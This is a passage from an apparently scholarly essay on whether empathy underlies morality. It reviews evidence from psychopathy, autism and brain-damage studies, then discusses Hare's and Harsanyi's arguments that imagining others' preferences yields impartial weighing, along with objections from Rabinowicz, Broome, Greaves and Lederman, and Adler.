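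To test this, Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals about acts such as hitting another child and talking in class. Most people think talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. The psychopaths didn't make this distinction and, surprisingly, said both would still be wrong. Blair suggested they wanted to show they had reformed. Autistic children did make the distinction, even those who failed tests of false belief like the one about Maxi's chocolate. Blair concluded that a conscience depends on reacting to distress, not on understanding minds.

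The Kantian philosopher Kennett, by contrast, argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy at least as much as psychopaths do, taking empathy to involve imagining other people's points of view. If autistic people can still be conscientious, a lack of empathy can't be the reason that psychopaths are not. In her view, the thought that something is a reason to act can move autistic people directly. Psychopaths tend to be careless about reasons in general. They abandon their own plans on a whim and hardly seem to mind what will happen to them in a few years, so their indifference to others may be part of this general carelessness.

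A supporter of Blair can reply that Kennett is looking at the wrong kind of empathy. Blair also measured people's skin responses to pictures of someone in distress. Psychopaths responded less than other offenders, but autistic children responded about as much as other children. Autistic people may therefore find perspective-taking hard and still have the feeling Blair thinks is important. Another philosopher, Victoria McGeer, objected in 2008 that autistic people may take rules seriously because they have a strong wish for order. A Humean would call that wish a desire, even though it isn't concern for anyone.

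Later evidence counts against Blair's claim that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from other rules. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that half were acts people consider wrong even without a rule against them, so calling everything wrong would no longer make a prisoner look good. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the list, though IQ did. If psychopaths know what is wrong and do it anyway, they pose a difficulty for rationalists like May, who think that moral beliefs normally motivate people. Blair could still say that psychopaths lack the feeling that would make this knowledge matter to them.

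The comparison would be weak evidence even if nobody disputed these findings, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Psychopaths are often impulsive and relatively fearless, and either trait could get people into trouble regardless of what they feel for others.

### Whether psychopaths understand others without sharing their feelings

Researchers who study offenders usually measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The cutoff for psychopathy is usually a total of 25 or 30. Some items are about personality, including lack of empathy, and others are about antisocial behaviour, so people with high scores behave badly partly by definition. Someone equally cold who never broke a rule would get a lower score.

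Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined 477 records with 142,692 participants. People with more psychopathic traits scored lower on affective empathy (g = −0.40) and, by a smaller margin, on cognitive empathy (g = −0.22). This only loosely fits the usual picture of psychopathy as a lack of affective empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the more psychopathic group still have more affective empathy than the other group's average.

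The same meta-analysis found the opposite pattern in groups selected for antisocial behaviour, who did worse on cognitive empathy (−0.43) but only slightly worse on affective empathy (−0.11). So people who behave badly are not typically like the con man. Many may misread others, perhaps by seeing hostility where there is none.

Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) were much more sceptical in *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?*. They reviewed 66 studies of a total of 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists, and 89% of the 1,672 reported effects were not statistically significant. Lack of empathy counts towards a high score on the checklists, yet high scorers showed little sign of lacking empathy when researchers tested them. Larsen and colleagues infer that courts should not treat a high score as evidence that a prisoner lacks empathy.

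These findings can both be true, partly because averaging effect sizes is different from counting significant results. The studies in Larsen and colleagues' review had about 87 participants on average. If the true difference in affective empathy is 0.40, as in the meta-analysis, a study comparing two groups of 43 would find a significant result only about 45% of the time. For cognitive empathy, with a true difference of 0.22, it would find one about 17% of the time. Most results would therefore be null even though both differences were real.

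But the actual figure was 11%, lower than either of these, so small samples can't be the whole explanation. Studies with high statistical power, which are better at detecting real differences, also had more null results (89%) than studies with low power (81%). We would expect the reverse if there were a real difference. Larsen and colleagues suspect that some of the positive findings are false.

Many of the effects they counted came from tests of recognising emotions, which is a kind of understanding, so the classic argument predicts that psychopaths will do well on them. A researcher who tests six emotions against three psychopathy scores adds 18 effects to the count, but may have expected only one or two to be significant. Many studies probably also compared prisoners with other prisoners, who may not be very empathic either.

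*No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022), a meta-analysis, covers a much wider range of people and measures. It combined 72 articles that mostly studied the general population, and found that psychopathy correlated −.29 with Davis's concern scale and −.22 with his perspective-taking scale. But in the general population, researchers often measure both psychopathy and empathy with questionnaires. Someone who says on one form that he doesn't care who gets hurt will probably deny on the next that he has tender feelings for people in trouble, so the correlations partly reflect how consistently people describe themselves.

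Performance tests of understanding give different results from self-ratings. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with more psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy much lower (−.54) but were no worse at identifying emotions in pictures. Their affective empathy was lower on both the questionnaire (−.40) and the picture test (about −.35), though both measures are self-ratings. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* also reports that women with high scores on a psychopathy checklist interpreted harmful and helpful scenes as accurately as other inmates did.

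Missing data may also inflate pooled results. Larsen and colleagues chose not to calculate an average because over a third of the studies left out necessary statistics and more than a fifth of all test results were unreported. About half the data would have been missing or guessed. Researchers are more likely to leave out a null result than one that shows a difference, so averaging the rest probably exaggerates the difference.

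Still, some difference in concern seems real, even among prisoners. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* reports that men with high psychopathy checklist scores described themselves as less concerned about others and less inclined to take their perspective. Once the analysis allowed for the overlap between the two scales, only the difference in concern remained. This finding also relies on self-report, and it is about concern rather than shared feeling. Psychopaths probably care less than other people on average, but the evidence doesn't show that they are blind to feelings the way a colour-blind man is blind to red.

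### Whether psychopaths can share feelings when asked

The results of two brain-scanning studies from 2013 seem to conflict on this point. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 male prisoners pictures of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door. The men imagined some of the accidents happening to themselves and others to someone else. When they imagined themselves, the 37 men with high psychopathy scores had stronger responses in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex than the 40 men with low scores. When they imagined someone else, the high-scoring men's insula and amygdala responded less.

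The high scorers also had more activity in the ventral striatum when they imagined someone else in pain. Decety and colleagues suggest that they may have enjoyed it. But Klimecki and Singer's volunteers also had more activity there after training in compassion, so the same signal would indicate cruelty in one experiment and kindness in the other.

In the other study, *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men videos of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting other hands. They also touched the participants in similar ways to find which brain regions responded to the participants' own experiences. When the offenders simply watched the videos, these regions were less active than in the other men. The difference shrank when the researchers told everyone to try to feel with the people in the videos.

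The instructions may explain why the results differ. Decety and colleagues told the men only to imagine that the accident was happening to "someone else", which they could do without trying to feel anything. There was also no condition in which the men just watched, so the experiment couldn't show whether imagining someone else had increased the response. Burghart and Mier describe a third experiment, by Arbuckle and Shane, in which 22 parolees tried to increase their concern for people in pain. Activity in regions associated with affective empathy rose, including among parolees with high psychopathy scores.

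*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most earlier research recorded how psychopaths reacted without giving them any instructions. That research therefore didn't show what they can do. If Meffert's result is right, Cleckley's comparison with colour-blindness is misleading, since a colour-blind man can't see red when a researcher asks him to try. Psychopaths would have the capacity to share feelings but not the habit. They might seldom share feelings because they don't care about people, in which case Blair would have reversed cause and effect.

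The evidence for this is mostly from brain scans, though, so *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative. An offender's brain could respond more because he was paying closer attention. *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits* (Mayer, 2018) provides a little evidence about behaviour. Violent offenders shared less money than other people in a dictator game, but both groups shared substantially more after watching videos intended to arouse empathy.

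### Whether autistic people lack understanding

The classic argument also depends on the claim that autistic people have trouble understanding others. In 2010, Jones, Happé and colleagues tested both this claim and the one about psychopathy in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they cared less about the victims of aggression, but could work out what people were thinking. Autistic boys had trouble working out what people were thinking, but said they cared about victims as much as other boys did. These results fit the argument, though the groups were small and the boys' caring was self-reported.

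Kennett's version seems to need more than this, because autistic people who share other people's feelings can't show that reason alone is enough. Many autistic people apparently do share them. Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic people while someone else received painful shocks. The anterior insula responded less in people with alexithymia, which is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Autism made no difference to this response once alexithymia was taken into account.

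A 2019 meta-analysis by Kinnaird and colleagues found alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own feelings, in about half of autistic people and about 5% of other people. This could explain why some earlier studies found less affective empathy in autism. But Burghart and Mier found that psychopathy also correlates with alexithymia (a correlation of .21), so alexithymia doesn't seem to be what makes a person callous.

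It is also unclear how much of the misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people comes from autistic people's difficulty in reading others. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that each group misunderstands the other, and called this the double empathy problem. If he is right, a psychologist who tests autistic people only on non-autistic faces and stories will find their difficulty but miss the difficulty non-autistic people have in reading them.

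In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a related idea, that autistic people communicate better with one another than with everyone else, by having people pass a story along a chain of eight. Chains of autistic people remembered as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In 2025 they repeated the experiment with 311 people and found no significant difference between any of the chains. The larger experiment therefore doesn't support the idea, but it doesn't suggest that autistic people communicate badly either. Passing on the details of a story is different from noticing that a friend is hurt, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well autistic people read feelings.

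When autistic people do have trouble understanding other minds, it can affect their moral judgments. Moran and colleagues (2011) found that autistic adults blamed people more for accidental harm than non-autistic adults did, for example when someone served a friend poison, thinking it was sugar. But such difficulties don't necessarily weaken their motivation to do right. Hu and colleagues (2021) offered participants money on the condition that a cause they considered bad would also benefit. Autistic participants were much more likely than non-autistic participants to refuse.

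That is good evidence of a conscience. It doesn't show where the conscience comes from, since Kennett could attribute the refusals to respect for a principle, McGeer to a love of order and Blair to a dislike of harm. Autistic people with severe alexithymia might be a better test. If they shared very little of what others felt and were still as conscientious as anyone else, it would be much harder to argue that adults need shared feeling to behave morally.

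### What brain damage does to the will to empathise

Some people lose part of a capacity in adulthood, so researchers can compare their behaviour before and after. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, a responsible and popular railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his brain. His speech, memory and intelligence seemed unharmed, but he no longer appeared to care about others' feelings or his own commitments. A modern patient, EVR, changed in a similar way after surgeons removed a tumour. Both men had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Doctors have called the result "pseudopsychopathy".

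Patients like these often recognise emotions poorly, but they might also be unwilling to try. Scheffer and colleagues investigated this with the Empathy Selection Task, in which people choose between sharing a stranger's feelings and describing the stranger's appearance. They also used a version in which people choose between judging someone else's reaction to a picture and judging their own. They tested patients with ventromedial damage. In a separate study, *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested patients with damage to the amygdala, a region many researchers connect with psychopathy.

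| Group | Chose to share a child's feelings | Chose to judge someone else's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Ventromedial study** | | |
| Ventromedial damage (13 patients) | 47% | 33% |
| Damage elsewhere (13 patients) | 44% | 33% |
| No brain damage (16 people) | 37% | 31% |
| **Amygdala study** | | |
| Amygdala damage (21 patients) | 43% | 37% |
| Damage elsewhere (22 patients) | 39% | 32% |
| No brain damage (24 people) | 52% | 40% |

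Neither kind of damage made people significantly less willing to empathise. Patients with amygdala damage, unlike the other two groups, found sharing a child's feelings no more unpleasant than describing the child, but they didn't choose to share feelings more often. Scheffer and colleagues think that sharing distress may bother these patients less, or that emotional apathy may make the two tasks feel much the same to them.

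Both studies were too small to detect anything but big differences. The amygdala patients had damage on only one side, so the other amygdala may have compensated. In the ventromedial study, Scheffer and colleagues didn't check whether the patients were bad at empathy. Choosing a deck of cards in a quiet laboratory is also undemanding, and patients with ventromedial damage are known for saying the right things in such settings and then behaving badly outside them.

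### What brain damage does to helping

Experiments that ask patients to give something up have found clearer differences. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* (Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel, 2018), participants overheard an actor talking about a personal tragedy, then played a game in which they could offer the actor money. Patients with ventromedial damage did not offer more to a partner they thought was suffering, while other participants did.

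In a larger experiment, 25 patients with ventromedial damage could earn money by squeezing a handle. On each trial, they chose between resting for one credit and squeezing at 30% to 70% of their full strength for two to ten credits. On half the trials, the credits went to an anonymous stranger. The patients earned about as much for themselves as other people did, but they earned roughly a quarter less for the stranger than either 40 people without brain damage or 15 patients with damage elsewhere did.

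Even after agreeing to help, patients with ventromedial damage squeezed hard enough only 87% of the time for the stranger, compared with 95% for themselves. People without brain damage managed about 97% in both cases. The patients could make the effort, so they must have been less motivated to make it for someone else. Damage near the midline made people less helpful, while damage further to the side made them more helpful than other ventromedial patients.

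The stranger in this experiment wasn't suffering, so there was no pain to share. These patients seem to have lost some of their willingness to work for another person's benefit, which is closer to a loss of concern. Scheffer and colleagues' patients, who had similar damage, were as willing as other people to empathise with strangers. The two experiments tested different patients, but together they suggest that a person can be willing to empathise without being willing to help.

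Amygdala damage has less consistent effects. One patient, known as SM, has damage to both amygdalae. She once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger, though she was poor, and walked several miles through a thunderstorm to comfort a friend. Her case suggests that amygdala damage alone does not make a person callous.

*Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite in five South African women with the same rare disease, which in their case had damaged only part of each amygdala. Each woman named eight people, from the person closest to her to a stranger on the street, and decided how much of a sum of money to share with each. The patients gave less than 16 healthy women, and their generosity fell more sharply as the recipients became less close to them. As far as the researchers could measure,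 differences in empathy didn't explain this.

In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher adds that one of the five patients was ungenerous even to her closest friend. He also mentions earlier research in which people with the disease sent *more* money than others did to partners who had failed to return it. He suggests that the amygdala helps people weigh their own interests against other people's, and that patients who can't do this fall back on simple defaults, such as trusting everyone in one game and keeping the money in another. This may be right, but a theory that allows a different default for each game can explain almost any result. With only five patients, one or two unusual people may also have produced much of the difference.

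### Maibom's argument from frontal patients

In *Feeling for others*, Maibom's doubts about concern draw on clinical cases of frontal lobe damage. She thinks that even without empathy or sympathy, people can refrain from harming others for other reasons, such as fear of harming themselves or reluctance to add to a cycle of violence. The patients Gage and EVR seem to fit this description, since both became inconsiderate and unreliable, but neither is known for attacking people.

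A defender of empathy can point out that these men grew up with normal brains. As children, they may have learned not to hurt people because they shared other people's distress, and kept the habit after the feeling had gone. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole without remorse and reasoned about moral problems much as children do, unlike patients whose damage came later. This fits the claim that feeling is necessary for moral *development*. But there were only two cases, and early damage may also have made it harder to learn from punishment.

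Maibom also argues that empathy conflicts with moral autonomy, the ability to govern oneself by one's own judgement. She reasons that people moved by empathy aren't autonomous, and that autonomous people don't need empathy to move them. This doesn't seem to follow, because a nurse who chooses to let her patient's feelings influence her, as in Vilhauer's account of rational sympathy, is still acting on her own judgement.

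Maibom argues against sympathy on the grounds that we can feel obliged not to harm ourselves without first sympathising with ourselves. If so, the motive not to harm may be more general than concern for others. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* provides some evidence for this. More callous patients were less averse to harming other people, which suggests that concern for others normally helps to restrain us. But they also tended to be less averse to harming themselves, which a loss of sympathy for others would not explain.

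## Whether imagining another's preferences gives them equal weight

A con man may know exactly what his victim wants and still give it no weight. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that anyone who fully imagined being the victim, and then sincerely asked what they *ought* to do, would have to weigh the victim's preferences as if they were their own. If Hare is right, treating other people's preferences fairly requires an accurate imagination and an understanding of the word "ought", but no separate feeling of concern.

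### Hare's argument

Hare gave the argument its fullest form in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. To judge sincerely that I ought to do something is to prescribe it, and for Hare prescribing something is a way of preferring that it happen.
2. Moral judgements are universal. If I ought to do something to you, then someone ought to do the same to me in any situation exactly like this one in which I have your place, including your character, beliefs and desires.
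3. To find out whether I can accept that, I have to imagine being in your place as you are, and so learn what I would want there.
4. If I fully know what I would want there, I now want the same thing, just as strongly, to happen in that situation.
5. I now have a preference of my own on each side, so I weigh them as I would weigh any two of my preferences, and the stronger wins.
6. The same goes for everyone my action affects. I therefore ought to do whatever best satisfies all our preferences taken together, which is the view known as preference utilitarianism.

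Step 3 requires imagine-other perspective-taking, which means imagining the situation as the other person experiences it, with that person's values. A nurse who imagines herself in the Jehovah's Witness's place and still wants the blood transfusion has kept her own values, so she has not done what Hare asks.

The new preference in step 4 is what Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, calls a conditional preference. I have it now, but it is about what should happen if I were in your place. In his example, I think that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam. When I imagine being Fred, who badly wants to keep his money, I come to want equally badly to keep it in that situation. If this is stronger than my original wish that he give, I have to conclude that he needn't. (The example leaves out the people Oxfam would help, whose preferences would count too.)

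Hare's example is a driver who wants to move someone else's bicycle so that he can park his car. Suppose there is nowhere else to park, so his preference for moving it has a strength of 5, while the cyclist's preference that he leave it alone has a strength of 2 (both numbers are made up). Once the driver has fully imagined being the cyclist, he also has a conditional preference of 2 against moving the bicycle. The balance is 5 − 2 = 3, so he ought to move it.

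Now suppose there is another space round the corner, but the cyclist has a bad knee and needs her bicycle right outside the door. His preference is only 2 and hers is 5. The balance is 2 − 5 = −3, so he ought to leave the bicycle where it is.

Hare compares this with a driver whose *own* bicycle is in the way. If moving it is a nuisance but having nowhere to park would be worse, he moves it, and he doesn't need a moral theory to decide. Hare thinks that imagining the cyclist's position turns a conflict between two people into an ordinary conflict between one person's preferences.

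### Whether knowing what I would want makes me want it

The philosopher Allan Gibbard named step 4 "conditional reflection". Hare thinks it follows from the meaning of "I". In his view, calling someone "I" partly means identifying with that person's preferences, so if I really think of the person in the imagined situation as me, I already want those preferences satisfied.

This is convincing for pain. If someone is about to put me in the place of a man being beaten, and to give me his hatred of it, I don't need a further reason to object. Other preferences are harder cases. Rabinowicz points out that I may know I would want to hurt people if I were a sadist, without now wanting anyone to get hurt in that case. Similarly, I know I would crave heroin if I were addicted to it, but I now want people to keep it from me if that ever happens. A nurse may imagine the faith of a Jehovah's Witness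 perfectly and still hope that, if she ever came to share it, the doctors would save her life anyway. Her conditional preference is the opposite of the patient's, even though she isn't missing any information about the patient.

Hare sometimes says that we should ask what people would want if they had fully taken in logic and the facts, an idea he took from the philosopher Richard Brandt. A person might then lose a craving. But the nurse would then give weight to a corrected version of the patient's preference, and she and the patient would disagree about whether the patient would keep the faith after correction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare was in any case inclined to give weight to all preferences, including uninformed ones.

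Fanatics cause a similar problem. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines a creditor who could have his debtor sent to prison, but who owes money himself. Most people in his position could not accept the principle that creditors should imprison their debtors. A man who hated unpaid debts enough might accept it and go to prison for his ideal, and Hare admitted that his argument did not work against such a man. By 1981 he was treating the ideal as one more preference, which wins only if it is stronger than all the preferences against it. This stops the fanatic from overriding everyone else. But it also means that when I imagine being the fanatic, I have to start wanting debtors to be imprisoned in the case where I am him, as much as he does. Most people who find his ideal cruel would not want that.

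The encyclopedia entry raises the same difficulty about Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo. For Hare's argument to work, I must want Napoleon to win, to some extent, in the imagined situation where I am Napoleon, but I must also be able to conclude that, all things considered, he ought to lose. It is hard to see how the meaning of "I" could guarantee exactly this much support and no more.

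Rabinowicz suggests that conditional reflection may be a requirement of rationality for people who trust their own judgement, rather than a truth about meaning. A similar principle holds for beliefs. If I know what I would believe in some situation, I should now believe it on the condition that the situation arises. Someone who breaks that rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Rabinowicz once hoped for a parallel argument about preferences. But the bets work only if there is some chance that the situation will arise, and there is no chance that I will be in exactly another person's position, with her whole character.

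Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, separates two claims that Hare treats as one. Conditional reflection might apply to what I would *prefer* in your place or to what I would *prescribe*. People can stand back from a prescription and ask whether it is right, so I may know that I would prescribe something in your place and still refuse to prescribe it now. Daskal is less sure that people can stand back from their preferences in this way, and Hare thought they couldn't.

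Daskal therefore defends a more modest argument, on which I must adopt only the prescriptions I take to be well informed about what matters. If you have learned to think too little of yourself, I may have to give your interests *more* weight than you do. He accepts that this argument constrains moral judgements but does not lead to utilitarianism by itself. It deals well with the sadist but is less help to the Witness, because a nurse who thinks the faith mistaken can now discount the refusal.

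Hare also thought that someone hasn't fully represented another person's preference unless they feel it as intensely as that person does. This brings him close to requiring affective empathy as well as perspective-taking. But people don't feel all their preferences. A Jehovah's Witness may calmly refuse a blood transfusion while the patient in the next bed is desperate for a cigarette. If the strength of a preference were the strength of the feeling, the preference for the cigarette would count for more.

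### Preferences about different situations

Even if conditional reflection is true, step 5 still has a gap. The philosophers G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson pointed it out in the 1980s, and Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to close it in 1996.

In Rabinowicz's example, a lecturer has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, who are already waiting for him. It is a beautiful day and he would like to cycle to the office, a preference with a strength of 4. John and Mary would rather he drove, because it is quicker, and their preferences have strengths of 3 and 2. A utilitarian adds up the preferences for and against cycling (4 − 3 − 2 = −1) and tells him to drive.

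After the lecturer imagines being each student, he has three preferences of his own, each about a different situation. He wants to cycle in the actual situation. He wants not to be kept waiting in an imagined situation in which he is John, and in another in which he is Mary. If he cycles today, he satisfies the first preference and frustrates neither of the others, because he is not John or Mary. By contrast, a driver whose own bicycle is in the way has two preferences about the same morning, and he can't satisfy both.

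Hare's answer relies on step 2. The lecturer has to prescribe the same thing for all three situations, so he applies his strongest preference to the other two and checks whether a stronger preference there overrides it. This works for two people, since the driver's preference of 5 outweighs the cyclist's 2, but it fails for three. The lecturer's preference of 4 is stronger than the 3 in John's situation and the 2 in Mary's. Together the students' preferences would total 5, but he compares his own with each separately, so he cycles.

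Persson suggested that the lecturer should pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. His average preference is then (4 − 3 − 2) ÷ 3 = −⅓, so he drives. But Hare wanted to base morality on logic and the facts, which include who the lecturer is.

Rabinowicz and Strömberg avoid the pretence. The lecturer starts with the preferences (4, −3, −2) and needs a single value, (x, x, x), because a moral judgement has to be the same for every situation. They propose that he change his preferences as little as possible. If he measures the change in the way we measure distances in space, he has to find the x that makes this sum smallest:

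(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)²

The answer is always the average, here −⅓, so he drives. Other ways of measuring the change give different answers. If he adds up the differences without squaring them, the answer is the middle value, −2. If he looks only at the largest difference, the answer is +½, and he should cycle. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why the squared measure should be the one that leads to utilitarianism. Squaring gives extra importance to large departures from anyone's preference, which looks like a concern for fairness, and utilitarians don't care about fairness for its own sake.

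The measure must also treat the actual and the imagined situations alike. A selfish lecturer would say that changing his preference about the actual situation is a much bigger change than changing his preferences about the imagined ones. Rabinowicz and Strömberg rule this out by appealing to universality, but this partly assumes the impartiality that the argument was supposed to produce.

Daniel Elstein suggested to Rabinowicz a different repair, in which the lecturer first turns each of his three preferences into a moral consideration that applies to all three situations. In the actual situation there is then a consideration with weight 4 in favour of cycling and considerations with weights 3 and 2 against it. These do conflict, and the balance is −1. Rabinowicz finds this closer to Hare and less question-begging, but he doesn't know what justifies turning each preference into a moral consideration,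 which seems to be the step a selfish person would refuse to take.

Zeno Vendler thought there was no gap to close. He says that when I imagine being John, I imagine this same situation as John sees it, so John's preference and mine are about the same thing. I think Rabinowicz's reply is the most important point in the debate. He says I endorse what I would want in an imagined situation because I care about what happens to *me*. If I am imagining John's point of view, the person who has to wait is John, and my concern for myself doesn't extend to him. So if the person in the imagined situation is me, my preferences don't conflict, and if it is John, I need some other reason to care about him.

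### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi made equal chances the basis of his own theory, which he first published in 1953. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes its central figure as a rational observer who has an equal probability of being any member of society. Let Uᵢ(x) be the utility of being person *i*, with that person's own tastes, in outcome *x*. If there are *n* people, the observer's expected utility is:

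V(x) = (1/n) × [U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x)]

Harsanyi concludes that the best outcome is the one with the highest average utility.

Leaving the bicycle alone counts as 0 for both the driver and the cyclist. If moving it is worth 5 to the driver and −2 to the cyclist, it is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−2) = 1.5 to the observer, so he is in favour. If the numbers are 2 and −5, it is worth −1.5 to him and he is against. These verdicts match Hare's, but the observer doesn't face the gap in Hare's argument, because he is evaluating a single gamble in which he might turn out to be either person.

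The difficulty is how to measure these utilities. Economists usually infer them from choices between gambles, using a method developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If the cyclist would just as soon walk home in the rain as take a 50% chance of losing her bicycle, the walk is half as bad for her as the loss. Choices like these let us compare one thing she cares about with another, but they don't determine the scale of her utilities. If we multiplied them all by ten, they would describe her choices equally well. Moving the bicycle would then give the observer ½ × 5 + ½ × (−20) = −7.5, and he would change his mind even though nobody's preferences had changed.

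Harsanyi therefore needs extended preferences, which are preferences between whole lives, where each life includes the preferences of the person living it. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. We cannot tell from these preferences whether Makena with her meat is better off than Laurence with his fish. An observer makes that comparison if he would rather eat meat as Makena, with her tastes, than eat fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. If he also has preferences between gambles over such lives, he can compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses.

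Greaves and Lederman think it can make sense to prefer being someone else. They think it is confused to object that Makena could not possibly be Laurence. In a well-known example by the philosopher John Perry, a shopper notices that someone is spilling sugar in a supermarket and then realises that he is the one spilling it. He learns something about which person he is, and preferences can be about that too. People can also prefer things they know are not so, as when someone with an incurable illness would rather be well.

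Gandjour repeats another standard objection, that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't measure how intensely people want things. A person may turn down a gamble because she dislikes risk, even though she wants the prize very much. If the objection is right, the observer may be averaging something other than well-being.

### Whether everyone would have the same extended preferences

If two observers have different extended preferences, they will put people's utilities on different scales and may reach opposite conclusions. Harsanyi thought observers would have the same extended preferences, at least if they were rational and well informed. People's preferences differ because their genes and upbringing differ, so he proposed including these causes in the description of each life. An observer would then evaluate an adventurous life, for example, together with everything that gives a person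 a taste for adventure. He thought that once the description was complete, nothing would be left to make observers disagree.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose that your age *t* affects how you value comfort *c* and excitement *e*, and that this function represents your preferences:

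U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.85 when you are 40 to 3.93 when you are 60. This rise doesn't show that you would like to be older, because U divided by t/100 represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age, and it falls from 9.63 to 6.55. Age determines which preferences you have, but neither function measures whether you prefer one age to another.

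Harsanyi's argument makes the same mistake on a larger scale. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because academics have some chance of adding to knowledge. He realises that being an academic is part of what made him care about knowledge, and that he would not care as much if he were a financial adviser. But he still cares about it now, and he can't escape his values by adding their causes to the description of a life. A financial adviser who values luxury will have the opposite extended preference.

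Broome considers a second argument for agreement. If I had every one of your characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so your life would be exactly as good for me as it is for you. It must then be equally good for anyone who imagines living it. Broome accepts this, but denies that everyone must therefore *prefer* the same lives. He doubts that every pair of lives has an objective ranking, and thinks that two people can give different weights to knowledge and luxury without either being irrational. The fact that I would prefer your life to someone else's also does not make it better.

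Greaves and Lederman develop this into a more general problem, using an academic called Olga and a banker called Neil. Harsanyi holds that an observer must accept each person's own preferences about that person's life. If Neil prefers banking, then Olga, when she considers being Neil, has to prefer being Neil the banker to being Neil the academic. But Olga may think so little of what bankers want that she would rather be an academic even if she had Neil's tastes and hated it. She understands Neil perfectly well. (Her case is also a counterexample to Hare's step 4.)

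Anyone who wants to base comparisons of well-being on extended preferences then has three options, and Greaves and Lederman reject all of them:

- **Allow that Olga is rational.** The theory can then imply that something is better for Neil although he doesn't prefer it, which contradicts the idea that people are better off when they get what they prefer.
- **Require rational people to respect whatever facts there are about who is better off, but let them disagree about the rest.** Two lives are then comparable only if no two rational people disagree about them. In a whole country there is nearly always someone who disagrees, such as a person who thinks education is a curse, so hardly any two people's lives would be comparable.
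- **Require rational people's preferences to match the facts about who is better off exactly.** Everyone then agrees, but the theory goes round in a circle. One life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life. It is like explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with correct beliefs about arithmetic.

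Greaves and Lederman don't conclude that comparisons are impossible. If Donald gives $5 for a mosquito net, the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain far more than he loses. They suggest that comparisons might instead depend on where an outcome falls in each person's own ranking, or on basic facts about how strongly people want things. On either view, imagining being someone else might help us find out how well off that person is, but it would not make the comparison true.

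### Adler's turn to sympathy

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, thinks Harsanyi chose the wrong attitude for his observer. Harsanyi relies on what he calls "imaginative empathy", in which the observer takes on another person's tastes, education and values. But an observer can't take on some characteristics without ceasing to be herself. Gandjour reports Adler's example of an observer born in 1980 who has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD. If people could not have been born at a completely different time, she can't fully put herself in either position.

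Adler also objects that an observer may prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person living it. Suppose five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. An observer who is already impartial may not care whether she is the poorest or the richest of them, since the distribution is the same either way. But the richest is surely better off, other things being equal. Gandjour replies that Harsanyi wants his observer to make moral judgements, not selfish ones. This seems to miss the point, because the equal chances are supposed to make the observer impartial, and she needs to know how well off each person is before she can average their well-being.

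Adler's solution is to replace empathy with concern, which he calls sympathy. His observer asks which outcome she would prefer if she cared wholeheartedly about the other person, instead of imagining that she becomes him. She takes into account everything she knows about him, including when he was born. To compare two people, she also relies on her judgement of how well off each is. Adler doesn't expect all sympathetic observers to agree, and he bases comparisons on many of them together.

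Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement about who is better off is a belief, not a preference, so Adler no longer derives comparisons from preferences alone. That is true, but it matters only to people who think well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

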